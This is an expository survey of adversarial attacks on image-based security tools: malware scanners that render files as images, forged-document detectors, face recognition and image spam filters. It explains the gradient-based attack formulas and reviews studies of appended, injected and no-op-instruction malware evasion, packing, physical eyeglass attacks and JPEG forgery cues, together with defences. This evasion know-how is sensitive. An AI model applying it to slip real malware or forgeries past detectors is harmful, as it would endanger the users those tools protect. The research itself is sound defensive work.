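# Adversarial examples against image-based security tools

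## How image-based security tools decide, and how an adversarial example misleads them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model misjudge it. Image-based security tools use such models to make security decisions from images. They include malware scanners that convert program files into images, detectors of forged documents, face recognition at doors or logins, and filters that look for spam or banned text in images. Each of these tools faces people who gain when it fails, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs is only a partial measure of its reliability.

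### From capture to action

The four tools follow the same steps. The tool first obtains an image: a camera photographs a face, a customer uploads a scan of a payslip, a mail server receives a picture, or a malware scanner lays out the bytes of a program as rows of grey pixels. Software then crops, straightens or resizes the image, and a model turns it into a score. The tool compares the score with a threshold, the value at which its decision changes, and acts on the result by, for example, opening a door, sending the payslip to a clerk, removing the message or quarantining the file. Filters for text in images often have an extra step, optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the picture into characters before the filter evaluates the words.

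Preparation shapes what the model receives. Neural networks for images usually accept only one size. *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (Quiring, 2021) gives 224 by 224 pixels for one well-known network and 299 by 299 for another, so almost every picture has to be shrunk first. *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them* (Sharif, 2019) describes a face recognition system in which software first moves the face into a standard pose and resizes it. The network then gives a probability for every person it was trained to recognize. The system names the most likely person, though stricter versions do so only if the probability exceeds the threshold.

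An attacker can also target the resizing step. In the image-scaling attacks that Quiring analyses, slight changes to a large picture cause it to become a quite different picture when the software shrinks it. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, because this happens before the model receives the picture.

A tool can fail in two directions, and what each failure means depends on the job.

| Tool | A miss | A false alarm |
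|---|---|---|
| Malware scanner | A malicious program gets through | The scanner blocks a harmless program |
| Forgery detector | A forged document passes as genuine | A genuine document goes to review or rejection |
| Face recognition for access | The system admits a stranger | The system locks out the rightful user |
| Face recognition against a watch list | A banned person walks past unrecognised | Guards stop an innocent visitor |
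| Filter for text in images | Spam or banned content reaches its readers | A harmless picture disappears |

Face recognition has two rows because its attackers have opposite goals. An attacker trying to pass a login needs impersonation, which means the system mistakes them for a chosen person. Evading a watch list requires only dodging, which means the system fails to recognise the attacker.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, sometimes by much more. Quiring describes a malware scanner that catches 99% of malicious programs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If there are a hundred harmless programs for every malicious one, the scanner raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. Few users would tolerate that, so the operator has a strong reason to require a higher score before the tool acts. This helps the attacker, who only has to bring a malicious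 file's score below the threshold, not down to the level of a harmless file.

### How it differs from ordinary evasion

People evaded security checks long before anyone studied neural networks. Malware authors pack their programs by encrypting the code, which decrypts itself when it runs, so a scanner that inspects only the file can detect little. Good forgers match the typeface and the paper, and an intruder can wear a mask. In each case, the evidence that would reveal the deception is missing from the image or hidden in it, and a careful person looking at the same image would probably do no better than the model.

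An adversarial example typically leaves the evidence in place. The attacker chooses an alteration for its effect on the model's score, and the alteration may mean nothing to a human observer. Malware authors have long disguised programs by swapping instructions for equivalent ones or rearranging the order in which code runs. In an experiment by Sharif, such disguises applied without guidance did not fool neural networks that examined the raw bytes of a file. When an optimisation procedure chose among similar transformations according to their effect on the network, the attack's success rate often came close to 100%.

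Definitions of an adversarial example vary. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as a harmless original. A rubber mask worn to fool a face recogniser would therefore count. The narrower definition, which covers only altered originals, is more useful for analysing tools because the two kinds of attack need different defences. An operator facing masks needs a liveness check, which tests whether a real face is in front of the camera, but that check may do nothing against a real face wearing patterned glasses.

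### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its answers fit the training data. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures the misfit: it is large when a model with weights θ gives an answer for input x that is far from the correct answer y. Training lowers the loss by changing θ. An attacker leaves θ alone and raises the loss by changing x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

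max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S

where δ is the perturbation, the difference between the altered and the original input, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use.

Usually S contains every perturbation up to some size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual measures of that size. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, and it stays small when many pixels change a little. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. None of these measures matches human perception well. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, yet for most images it is a large perturbation under any of them.

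The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong answer in advance and lowers the loss for that answer instead. The two are equivalent for a scanner that only separates malicious from harmless. For a face recogniser with thousands of people on file, an untargeted attack is enough to avoid being recognised (dodging), while passing as a particular person (impersonation) takes a targeted one. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal, so it means little without knowing which goal was used.

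Three methods for solving the problem are common in the literature. All use the gradient ∇ₓL, which shows whether a tiny increase in each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. This gradient is computed with the same procedure as the gradients used in training.

The fast gradient sign method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

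x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The method changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. It is quick because it needs only one gradient calculation, but it is not designed to find the smallest perturbation that would work.

Projected gradient descent repeats the move in smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

After each step, the projection Π pulls the image back into the allowed set, so the total change never exceeds the limit. Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They took this as a sign that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better. The result supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, since a few isolated perturbations that raise the loss far more could still exist.

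The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the question round. It sets no fixed limit and searches for a small perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong answer t:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

Here Zᵢ is the model's raw score for answer i. The term f falls as t's score rises relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once t leads by κ, so κ sets how confident the model should be in the wrong answer. The constant c balances this goal against keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut the success of earlier, weaker attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and found an adversarial example for every image they tested.

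Their paper also accounts for rounding. Image files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding to these values can spoil a very fine perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

An attacker may not want the smallest perturbation. Two research groups found systematic ways to build adversarial examples at about the same time. According to Sharif, one group sought the least visible change while the other sought the most confident error, and he considers the second aim better suited to security. An attack that barely crosses the threshold may fail after slight compression or a change in lighting.

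### A worked example

The effect is easiest to follow in a detector with no hidden layers. Suppose a forgery detector takes a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds up the results. A higher total counts as stronger evidence of forgery. Some weights are positive and others negative, and their average absolute value is 0.01.

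The attacker changes each pixel by 2/255, two steps on the usual 255-step scale. Pixels with positive weights get darker and pixels with negative weights get brighter, so every change pushes the total down. One pixel contributes about 0.01 × 2/255, or 0.00008, which is nothing. All 10,000 together contribute

10,000 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.78

If the detector converts its total into a probability with the standard logistic function, a document rated 60% likely to be forged drops to about 41%, so it passes if the threshold is 50%. A document rated 90% drops only to about 80%, and the detector still catches it. The attack lowers the total by a fixed amount, so whether it succeeds depends on how far the document started from the threshold.

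Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less, because about half of its changes move the score away from the attacker's goal. If every weight is 0.01 in size, random noise typically shifts the score by about 0.008, a hundredth of the shift the attacker produces. This is why a tool can handle a grainy scan correctly and still fail against a much fainter adversarial pattern.

Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, the shift is ε times the average weight times the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image even when the change to each pixel stays the same. They also tested a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on altered ones. The perturbation was a quarter of the full brightness range, so it was visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

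Neural networks are not linear, and researchers dispute whether the example also explains their weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for the same sum to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of that assumption. If it held, an image and its altered version should fall within one region where the network is exactly linear. They fell in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. However, Carlini and Wagner found that the raw score for the wrong answer climbs in nearly a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since the score may climb steadily along a path that crosses many small regions. The sum of many tiny pushes is probably a good intuition for how the attacks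 work, but an incomplete explanation of why networks are vulnerable to them.

### What the attacker knows, and how the input arrives

All three gradient methods assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. Outsiders rarely have this information. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs and can proceed in two ways.

One way to find an adversarial example is to query the tool repeatedly, adjusting the input after each result. If the tool returns a numerical score, the attacker can see whether the last change helped. A yes-or-no answer shows only which side of the decision boundary the input falls on, so the attacker generally needs more attempts. Quiring notes that such probing leaves a sequence of queries unlike normal use, which an operator can watch for. The number of attempts an attacker can make varies a lot between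 tools. Someone who can install a malware scanner on a private machine may test it for hours, whereas someone at a guarded door gets a few tries at most.

The other way is to build or obtain a surrogate model, attack it with full knowledge, and hope for transfer, the success of an adversarial example on a model it was not made for. Transfer happens because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar patterns, but transferred attacks succeed less often than direct ones. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, one network misclassified 89.4% of the examples computed on itself and 40.9% of those computed on a second network trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar gap with small colour photographs. A network hardened by adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box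 attack and 64% against transferred ones. Aiming for a more confident error makes transfer more likely. Carlini and Wagner raised κ, which controls that confidence, on an undefended network until the resulting examples also fooled a defended one. These results date from 2014 to 2017 and come from small benchmark images, so they don't show how often transfer would succeed against a commercial product today.

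Even in a "black-box" attack, an outsider can guess some of how the tool was built. Quiring notes that published papers describe the usual inputs, a handful of open-source libraries do most of the resizing, and many developers train on the same public data.

Attacks also differ in how the image reaches the tool. In a digital attack, the attacker submits a file and controls every value in it, as with a picture attached to an email or a document uploaded to an insurer. In a physical attack, a camera takes the picture. Sharif stresses that a person in front of a face recognition camera controls only their appearance, while lighting, pose and distance alter the picture in ways nobody can set in advance. Some tools accept both kinds of input. A document check may accept an uploaded file from one customer and require a live photograph from the next, and a perturbation that works in the file may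 stop working once it is printed and photographed.

### What the attacker must preserve

The size limit in the formulas is a proxy for the practical requirement that the altered object must still do its job, but it is often a poor one. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and they found no compelling case. Some attackers can make much larger changes than a small ε allows, while others have less freedom than the limit implies because they cannot set pixels at will.

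*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single limit with four constraints. An attacker must determine which changes are possible, which functions the object must keep, whether it would look plausible to a person inspecting it, and whether the change would survive ordinary processing such as compression or the removal of unused code.

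For malware, the main constraint is that the program must still run. An attacker altering a photograph needs only the new pixels, but one altering a program may know exactly which picture would fool the scanner and have no working file that produces it. Pixels made from bytes can often be converted back easily, but a file with bytes changed at random places will probably crash. Attackers are therefore limited to functionality-preserving changes, which alter the file but not the program's behaviour. An edit that lowers the scanner's score may require further edits to keep the program working, and these side effects can raise the score again. Proving that two programs behave identically is impossible in general, so Pierazzi and colleagues define success by a set of tests that both versions must pass.

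They found that earlier attacks on Android malware detectors fell short of these standards. One added entries that a simple clean-up for unused permissions could remove, and another risked changing what the app did. Their own method transplanted code from other apps to produce working programs that met all four constraints and evaded a leading Android classifier, taking minutes per app. That classifier did not work on images, so the result does not show how hard it is to meet the constraints against an image-based scanner.

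A forged document must carry the false name or amount, and it must look genuine to any clerk who sees it after the software does. A perturbation that hides the edit from the detector but leaves a visible haze over the figures fails the second requirement. If the customer has to photograph the page, the perturbation must also still fool the detector after the page is printed and photographed.

An attacker facing a camera needs a pattern that still fools the system after the camera has captured it. Sharif used printed eyeglass frames and built the physical limits into the optimisation. Neighbouring points had to blend smoothly, as they do in real images, and an ordinary printer had to be able to reproduce the colours. The frames also had to work across a range of head positions. How odd the wearer can look depends on who is watching. Gilmer and colleagues contrast an entrance where guards watch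 for suspicious behaviour with a stolen phone, where the thief can show the camera anything.

The sender of a spam image is the least constrained of the four. People must be able to read the text, but little else matters. There may not even be an original that the image must resemble, since spammers compose these images from scratch, using whatever backgrounds and distortions get them past the filter.

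## Malware scanners that read files as images

The malware scanner is the only one of the four tools whose input doesn't start as an image. Converting the program file to an image limits which changes an attacker can make and determines how much of each change reaches the model.

### From bytes to a picture

A byte is a number from 0 to 255, so the scanner can turn each one into a grey pixel, with 0 as black and 255 as white. It fills each row from left to right, starting a new row at a set width, until the file ends. Windows programs begin with the letters M and Z, which a computer stores as 77 and 90, so their images all start with the same two dark grey pixels. *COPYCAT* (Khormali, Abusnaina and colleagues, 2019), a study of attacks on these scanners, used one width for every file in a dataset, so larger files produced taller images. Other designs choose the width according to the file's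 size.

A program of 100,000 bytes, drawn 256 pixels wide with one byte per pixel, makes a picture of 391 rows, the last of them incomplete. If the network accepts only 224 by 224 pixels, the software has to shrink the picture until each pixel stands for about two bytes. For a program of 4.5 million bytes, each pixel stands for about 90 bytes, so most of the detail is lost before the picture reaches the network.

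Converting a file to an image preserves mainly its texture. A program file has separate sections for code, data, and resources such as icons, and each tends to have its own look. Long runs of zeros appear as black bands, while compressed data looks like television static. Variants of one malware family usually share much of their code, so their images look similar.

Nataraj and colleagues introduced this method of classifying malware in 2011. *The Road Less Traveled* (Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti, 2025) reports that Nataraj's group measured the texture of 9,458 malware images with standard image filters and assigned 98% of them to the correct one of 25 families, without disassembling or running the programs. Later researchers mostly replaced the hand-picked filters with convolutional neural networks, which slide many small filters across the image and learn during training what each should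 respond to.

Every file in that collection was malicious. Sorting malware into families helps an analyst who already knows that a file is dangerous, but a scanner has to separate malicious files from harmless ones. *Security Through the Eyes of AI* (Brosolo, Conti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 100 papers on the subject, calls the first task classification and the second detection. An attacker who makes a classifier confuse two kinds of malware has not evaded detection.

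High accuracy on the standard collections may also overstate how well the method works. *Through the Static* (Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti, 2025), a replication study of six image classifiers, describes a 2019 test in which Beppler and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with a broader, unfiltered set of files. Beppler's group found biases in how earlier researchers had chosen their samples, large enough to produce unrealistic results, and concluded that classifiers relying on texture alone perform poorly on malware in circulation.

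### STAMINA, and whether any product uses the method

In 2020, Microsoft reported on a much larger test, STAMINA (static malware-as-image network analysis), a joint study with Intel Labs. The researchers used a dataset of 2.2 million file hashes, short fingerprints that each identify one file. They divided it by date into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for the final test. This is more demanding than a random division because a scanner in use always has to classify files newer than the ones it was trained on. The researchers took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and retrained its last part on pictures of programs.

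STAMINA's results depended heavily on the threshold. With a strict threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless files, it caught 87.05% of the malicious ones. With a looser threshold it caught 99.66%, but flagged 2.58% of the harmless files. For an organisation that receives a million harmless files and 10,000 malicious ones, the strict threshold would raise 1,000 false alarms and miss about 1,300 malicious files, while the looser one would raise 25,800 false alarms and miss 34. An operator who can't tolerate that many false alarms would therefore miss about one malicious file in eight, even without an adversarial attack.

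STAMINA was also less effective on large applications because it had to turn billions of pixels into a JPEG image and then shrink the image. Microsoft's researchers thought classifiers that use a file's metadata were better suited to such cases. This weakness is awkward for a security tool because making a file bigger is one of the easiest changes an attacker can make.

Microsoft presented STAMINA as research and named no product that used it. It mentioned that its security products already used deep learning, for instance to detect malicious scripts, but it described running models like STAMINA on customers' machines as future work. The academic attacks target models that the researchers trained themselves. For *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection*, Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021) built their own detector because they could find no open-source code for one. Nothing in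 this work confirms that a commercial scanner relies on images, so the attack success rates describe research models.

### Why altered pixels do not produce working malware

The obvious attack is to perturb the pixels of a program's image, as with any other image. Khormali and colleagues tried this on a small convolutional network trained on 10,678 malicious Windows files from nine families and 1,000 harmless programs from Windows 10. The network classified each file as harmless or as a member of one of the nine families, with 99.12% accuracy. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They also used the momentum iterative method, which carries part of each gradient step into the next, and DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point where the model's classification changes.

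All five attacks made the network give a wrong answer in more than 99% of cases, and they changed between 71% and 89% of the pixels. In a program, unlike a photograph, a faint change can be as destructive as a large one. In the machine code of an ordinary PC, the value 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal", so changing a pixel's brightness by one step can reverse a decision the program makes. The usual measures of perturbation size don't reflect this.

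Resizing also prevents an attacker from simply converting an altered picture back into a file. The pictures in this experiment had about 10,240 pixels, so each pixel stood for roughly 100 bytes of a one-megabyte program. Khormali and colleagues acknowledge that pixel attacks assume access to an image the scanner normally makes itself, and that they would not work against a scanner that starts from the file.

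They report that none of the altered files ran. The same was true of malware written for internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers. On that malware, four of the five attacks fooled a second network every time and changed 87% to 92% of the pixels. They don't describe how they tried to run the files, but with most of the bytes altered, there is little doubt that the files would fail.

### Appending and injecting

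If changing a program's bytes would break it, an attacker can add bytes instead. The operating system loads the parts listed in the file's header and normally ignores whatever follows them, but a scanner that converts the whole file to an image includes the extra bytes. Khormali and colleagues used this in two attacks they called COPYCAT. In the padding version, they ran one of the five pixel attacks and attached the resulting image to the original as extra rows. In the injection version, they took a complete program from another class and placed its bytes where the original program would never execute them, usually at the end.

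Padding requires full knowledge of the model. Its best result was 79.9%, and the chart's caption describes the files counted as harmless ones that the network misclassified after the researchers added malicious material. These errors are false alarms, which don't help a malware author. Injection requires neither gradients nor access to the model's weights, but someone still has to choose a suitable program to add.

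Much of the attack's success comes from dilution. If an attacker adds 4.4 MB to a 100 KB malicious file, the original makes up only about 2% of the resulting 4.5 MB. In an image 224 pixels high, it fills the top five rows, and the rest shows an ordinary program. A 1 MB malicious file would fill about 19% of the image. The evidence is still in the file, but it takes up so little of the image that the attack relies more on replacing most of the network's input than on a subtle flaw in the network.

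The table below shows the results for Windows malware. The last column is for the same files tested on another network, which had no convolutional layers.

| Harmless program added | Any wrong answer | Accepted as harmless | Accepted as harmless by the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 MB | 76.2% | 56.1% | 23.7% |
| 1.4 MB | 90.2% | 37.8% | 18.1% |
| 3.5 MB | 89.3% | 63.0% | 42.3% |
| 4.4 MB | 98.9% | 73.5% | 34.4% |

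The study's headline success rate of 98.9% includes every wrong answer, even those that put a file in the wrong malware family, which a scanner would still block. The attack got 73.5% of the malware files classified as harmless.

Khormali and colleagues found that larger additions to the malware generally worked better. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 1.4 MB program was less effective than the 1.2 MB one. Four programs are too few to separate the effect of size from that of content.

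The attacks transferred to the other network less well than the paper's summary suggests. Khormali and colleagues report an evasion rate of up to 89.28% there, but that figure again counts any wrong answer, and at most 42.3% of the malicious files passed as harmless. The scanner for connected devices labelled files only as malicious or harmless, so every misclassified malicious file passed as harmless. With 11.5 MB added, this happened to 96.5% of malicious files on the original network and 80% on the other. With 3.6 MB added, the rates were 95.5% and 36.75%. An attacker who could test only on a surrogate model would not have seen that drop. The 11.5 MB addition transferred better, but it is a lot of extra data to deliver to a cheap router.

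*COPYCAT* also states that all the padded and injected files were executable, but it describes no test of this, such as running them in an isolated machine or comparing each program's behavior before and after the change. The claim rests on the argument that bytes the program never reaches can't affect it. This is plausible for data at the end of a file, but it doesn't replace the tests that Pierazzi and colleagues require. *AIMED-RL*, another study of adversarial malware for Windows, reports that changes meant to preserve a program's behavior can still corrupt the file, so it treats an integrity check as vital.

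The origin of the malicious Windows samples adds to the doubt. They came from a Microsoft competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and reportedly lack the program header that Windows needs to start them. If so, nobody could have run the altered versions without first rebuilding the header, and Khormali and colleagues mention no such step. The classifier could also have learned to separate malicious from harmless files by the top rows of the image, where the header would appear, because the harmless programs came straight from Windows 10 and presumably had their headers. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo and colleagues mapped which regions of an image influenced a similar network, and the header area was among the most important for many malware families.

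### Instructions that do nothing

Appended data is also weak because a scanner can cut it off before making the picture. Benkraouda and colleagues therefore placed their changes inside the program's code, among instructions that the computer executes. Machine code allows many instructions that change nothing, such as adding zero to a number. A program should behave as before with these scattered through it, and a filter can't remove them as easily as a block of bytes at the end.

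The procedure starts by opening small gaps between the original instructions. A modified Carlini-Wagner attack then looks for the best perturbation within those gaps:

minimise ‖Mδ‖₂ + C · f(x + Mδ)

Here x is the image of the program with its gaps, δ is the perturbation, and f and C have the same roles as f and c in the original attack. The mask M is new. It is 1 at each pixel in a gap and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying δ by M cancels any change to the original instructions.

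The bytes that this search produces are rarely valid instructions, and even more rarely instructions that have no effect. The procedure therefore replaces the contents of each gap with the no-effect instructions whose byte values are closest in straight-line distance. This replacement is like the rounding that Carlini and Wagner had to allow for with photographs, but much coarser, and it can undo part of the attack. If the detector still classifies the result as malware, the search starts again from that result, up to ten times.

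On one family of small programs, averaging 622 instructions each, the attack got 172 of 174 samples (98.9%) accepted as harmless. COPYCAT also reached 98.9%, but its comparable result is 73.5%. Each file took about 78 seconds and grew by 36% on average. In the two failures, the search kept returning to the same unsuccessful solutions. The attack also succeeded on 9 of 11 much larger programs, with at least 200,000 instructions each, but took up to about six hours per file. Programs with very little code resisted the attack because they had too few gaps.

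The detector was a modest target. Its malicious examples came from Nataraj's collection and its harmless ones from a separate collection of about 150 programs, so the network may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. To balance the two, the researchers trained on only a small subset of the malware. The attack used the detector's gradients, and the researchers don't report testing the finished files on any other model.

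The evidence that the altered programs still work is weaker than the evidence that they fool the detector. Benkraouda and colleagues argue that functionality is preserved "by construction", since every inserted instruction has no effect. But inserting bytes moves all the code after them. Many jumps in machine code are stored as distances, and references to data may depend on position, so the attacker has to correct these or the program will go to the wrong place. The paper doesn't explain how this was done, and it leaves checking that the files execute to future work. The malware set also consisted of images. Bytes can be read back from an image that hasn't been shrunk, but the researchers don't describe rebuilding and running any program. They showed that images of programs with inserted instructions can fool the network, and it is reasonable to infer, though they didn't demonstrate it,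 that working malware could do the same.

The choice of code changes seems to matter more than changing the code at all. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo and colleagues ran malware through a program that swaps instructions for equivalent ones without regard to the classifier. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its family assignments that are correct with the share of each family's members it finds, fell only from 87.8% to 84.7%. They explain that such scattered substitutions barely affect the image's texture. The contrast with Benkraouda's attack resembles Sharif's finding that disguises failed without guidance and succeeded with it, but the comparison isn't clean because Benkraouda's group also enlarged the files by a third and attacked a detector rather than a family classifier.

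### When the attacker can add only a little

One group found image classifiers to be harder targets than other scanners. Mekdad, Naseem and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Image-Based Malware Detection Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared an image classifier with MalConv, a well-known convolutional network that processes the bytes of a file in their original order without arranging them into a picture. The attacks could add bytes worth at most 10% of the file. The project page, Florida International University's *Robustness of Image-based Malware Detection against Adversarial Attacks*, gives the evasion rate for each attack:

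| Attack | Image classifier | MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| Appending random bytes | 5.66% | 54.66% |
| Appending bytes from harmless files | 5.11% | 44.22% |
| Gradient attack with random bytes | 100% | 55.18% |
| Gradient attack with bytes from harmless files | 46.69% | 55.19% |

The often-quoted 5% applies only to the two black-box appending attacks, and it doesn't contradict COPYCAT's results because those attacks added far less to each file. A file that grows by 10% still fills 91% of its own picture, and the new bytes took up about nine rows of this study's 100 by 100 images. COPYCAT's additions could leave the malware with only 2% of the picture. The low figures show that a small block of bytes chosen without using gradients has little effect on a picture. The 10% limit would have ruled out both COPYCAT's megabytes of added data and the average 36% growth in Benkraouda's experiment.

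The advantage disappeared when the attacker had access to the gradients. The image classifier failed every time against the attack with random bytes, considerably worse than MalConv. *Feasibility of Malware Visualization Techniques against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, an earlier poster from the same university by Oz, Naseem and colleagues, had reported evasion rates of at most a few per cent for all four attacks. It concluded that image classifiers needed no adversarial training, because adversarial noise in the image would break the program when the image was converted back. This is true of unrestricted pixel attacks, as COPYCAT showed, but the 2024 results show that an attack can use the gradient while changing only bytes that are safe to change.

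It is unclear what "evasion" means in these figures. According to the project page, the attacker aims to make malware pass for harmless software. But the page describes a classifier that sorts malware by family, and the poster mentions only the nine malware families from the Kaggle competition. If the classifier had no "harmless" class, every evasion was a case of malware from one family being classified as another.

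### Linux files

Most attack research concerns Windows, although Linux runs many servers and connected devices. Hrdonka and Jureček (2026), in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, built a generator for ELF, the standard format of Linux programs. It modifies copies of a malicious file using twelve kinds of changes that preserve the file's functionality. After each change it scores the copy with the detector, then keeps the copies that score as least malicious and changes those further. It needs the detector's scores but not its gradients.

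The generator got 67.74% of the malicious files past MalConv, or 105 of 155 as calculated from the study's percentages. The most effective changes added text strings typical of harmless programs, and the detector seemed to respond to such strings wherever they appeared in the file. These changes may not work against image classifiers, because a short string can disappear when the software shrinks the image. The MalConv model was also a fairly weak detector, since Hrdonka and Jureček had trained it on only 882 files.

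Their review of earlier work includes an attack closer to the image-based case, ADVeRL-ELF, which Ravi and colleagues presented in 2025. It inserts no-effect instructions into malware for ARM processors, which many connected devices use. It chooses the changes by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. The attack succeeded in 59.5% of cases against ResNet18, an 18-layer network of a type developed for photographs. Benkraouda and colleagues reached 98.9% with a similar idea, but the programs, processors and models were different, so there are several possible reasons for the gap.

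An attack's success against a research model is a poor guide to its success against a finished product. Hrdonka and Jureček cite a 2024 attack on Windows scanners that evaded one research classifier in 53.84% of cases, MalConv in 11.41%, and leading antivirus engines in 2.31% on average. Another attack evaded MalConv in 97.72% of cases but three antivirus programs in only 32% to 48%, a drop of at least half.

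### Packing

A malware author may not need an adversarial example, because packing also changes the image. Packing is an older technique that compresses or encrypts a program, which then restores itself when it runs. Noise replaces the familiar textures in the image, and the image's size and proportions change.

In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell apart 15 malware families that had circulated between 2015 and 2022, then ran the files through a common open-source packer. The network's F1 score fell from 87.8% to 35.7%. Maps of the image showed that the regions with the most influence on the network moved from the header at the top towards the bottom, where this packer leaves any trailing data unchanged. Brosolo and colleagues report that Nataraj's group claimed in 2011 that the method withstood common disguises such as encrypted sections,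 but the newer result makes that hard to accept as a general rule.

The test had two limits. The researchers could pack only a quarter of their files, partly because some were already packed, and four malware families dropped out entirely. The test also measured confusion between families, so a scanner might still have flagged a packed file as malicious even if the network put it in the wrong family.

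Packing leaves traces that a defender can look for instead. In *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, Alkhateeb, Ghorbani and Habibi Lashkari (2025) trained networks on the same kind of byte image to detect only whether a file is packed. They report that the networks also recognised packing by tools absent from the training data. A scanner could use such a model to decide which files to unpack before judging their contents. It couldn't block every packed file, because legitimate developers also pack software to make it smaller or protect it from copying.

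### Training on attacked files

Another response is to include disguised files in the training data. When Brosolo and colleagues added packed and rewritten copies of their existing samples to the training set, the F1 score on packed malware rose from 35.7% to 51.1%, while the score on unaltered files stayed almost the same. This change is easy to make, but it closed less than a third of the gap in score between packed and unaltered files.

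Khormali and colleagues tested adversarial training on their image classifiers. They describe its aim with the standard formula

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the perturbation that harms the model most, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to keep the average loss E[…] low despite it. For the Windows model, this cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method from 99% to 9%. The success rate fell to 28% for projected gradient descent and 26% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, but was still 83% for DeepFool and 78% for the momentum method. For the connected-device model, the momentum method's success rate fell to 5%, but DeepFool's was still 97%. The researchers don't explain why the benefit was so uneven.

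The training procedure may be part of the reason. In the formula, the worst perturbation depends on the current weights, so it should change as the model learns. The algorithm in *COPYCAT* computes all its attacks once, against the original model, and then trains a new network on the mixture. The new network learns to resist attacks on the original model, which may differ from the attacks that would work best against the new one.

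A more serious limitation for a working scanner is that Khormali and colleagues trained and tested only on the five pixel attacks, which by their own account never produced a file that ran. They did not report whether the hardened models could resist injection, the attack they considered practical. They also warn that adversarial training depends on examples resembling the ones a real attacker would use, and a defender can't collect those for every attack in advance.

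## Detectors of forged and altered documents

Unlike malware, a forged payslip or identity card doesn't have to run, so the forger can change any pixel as long as the page still looks genuine. The change can be tiny. *TextSleuth* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assembled altered cards, documents and photographs of signs, and the false text in its main training and test sets covered only 2% to 3% of the picture on average.

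### What the detectors look for

Many documents reach a detector as JPEG files, and JPEG compression leaves a regular pattern that an edit can interrupt. The format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, from plain grey to fine stripes and checks. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) calculates how much of each pattern a block contains:

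F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

Here f(x,y) is the brightness of a pixel, with x and y running from 0 to 7. The indices u and v set how quickly the pattern varies across and down the block. C is 1/√2 for an index of 0 and 1 otherwise. The software then divides each F(u,v) by a step size from a table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number, which is called quantisation.

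Suppose a scanner saves a payslip with a step of 10 for one of the patterns. When a forger opens the file, every value for that pattern is close to a multiple of 10. The forger pastes in a new salary and saves the file with a step of 7. The old values 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 70 are now stored as 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, so 2, 5 and 8 hardly ever occur in the untouched part of the page. The pasted figures can produce 2, 5 and 8 if they were never saved with a step of 10. The difference is invisible on the page, but a detector can find it by counting the stored values. A small edit gives the detector few values to count, because a digit 16 pixels wide and 24 high covers only about six blocks.

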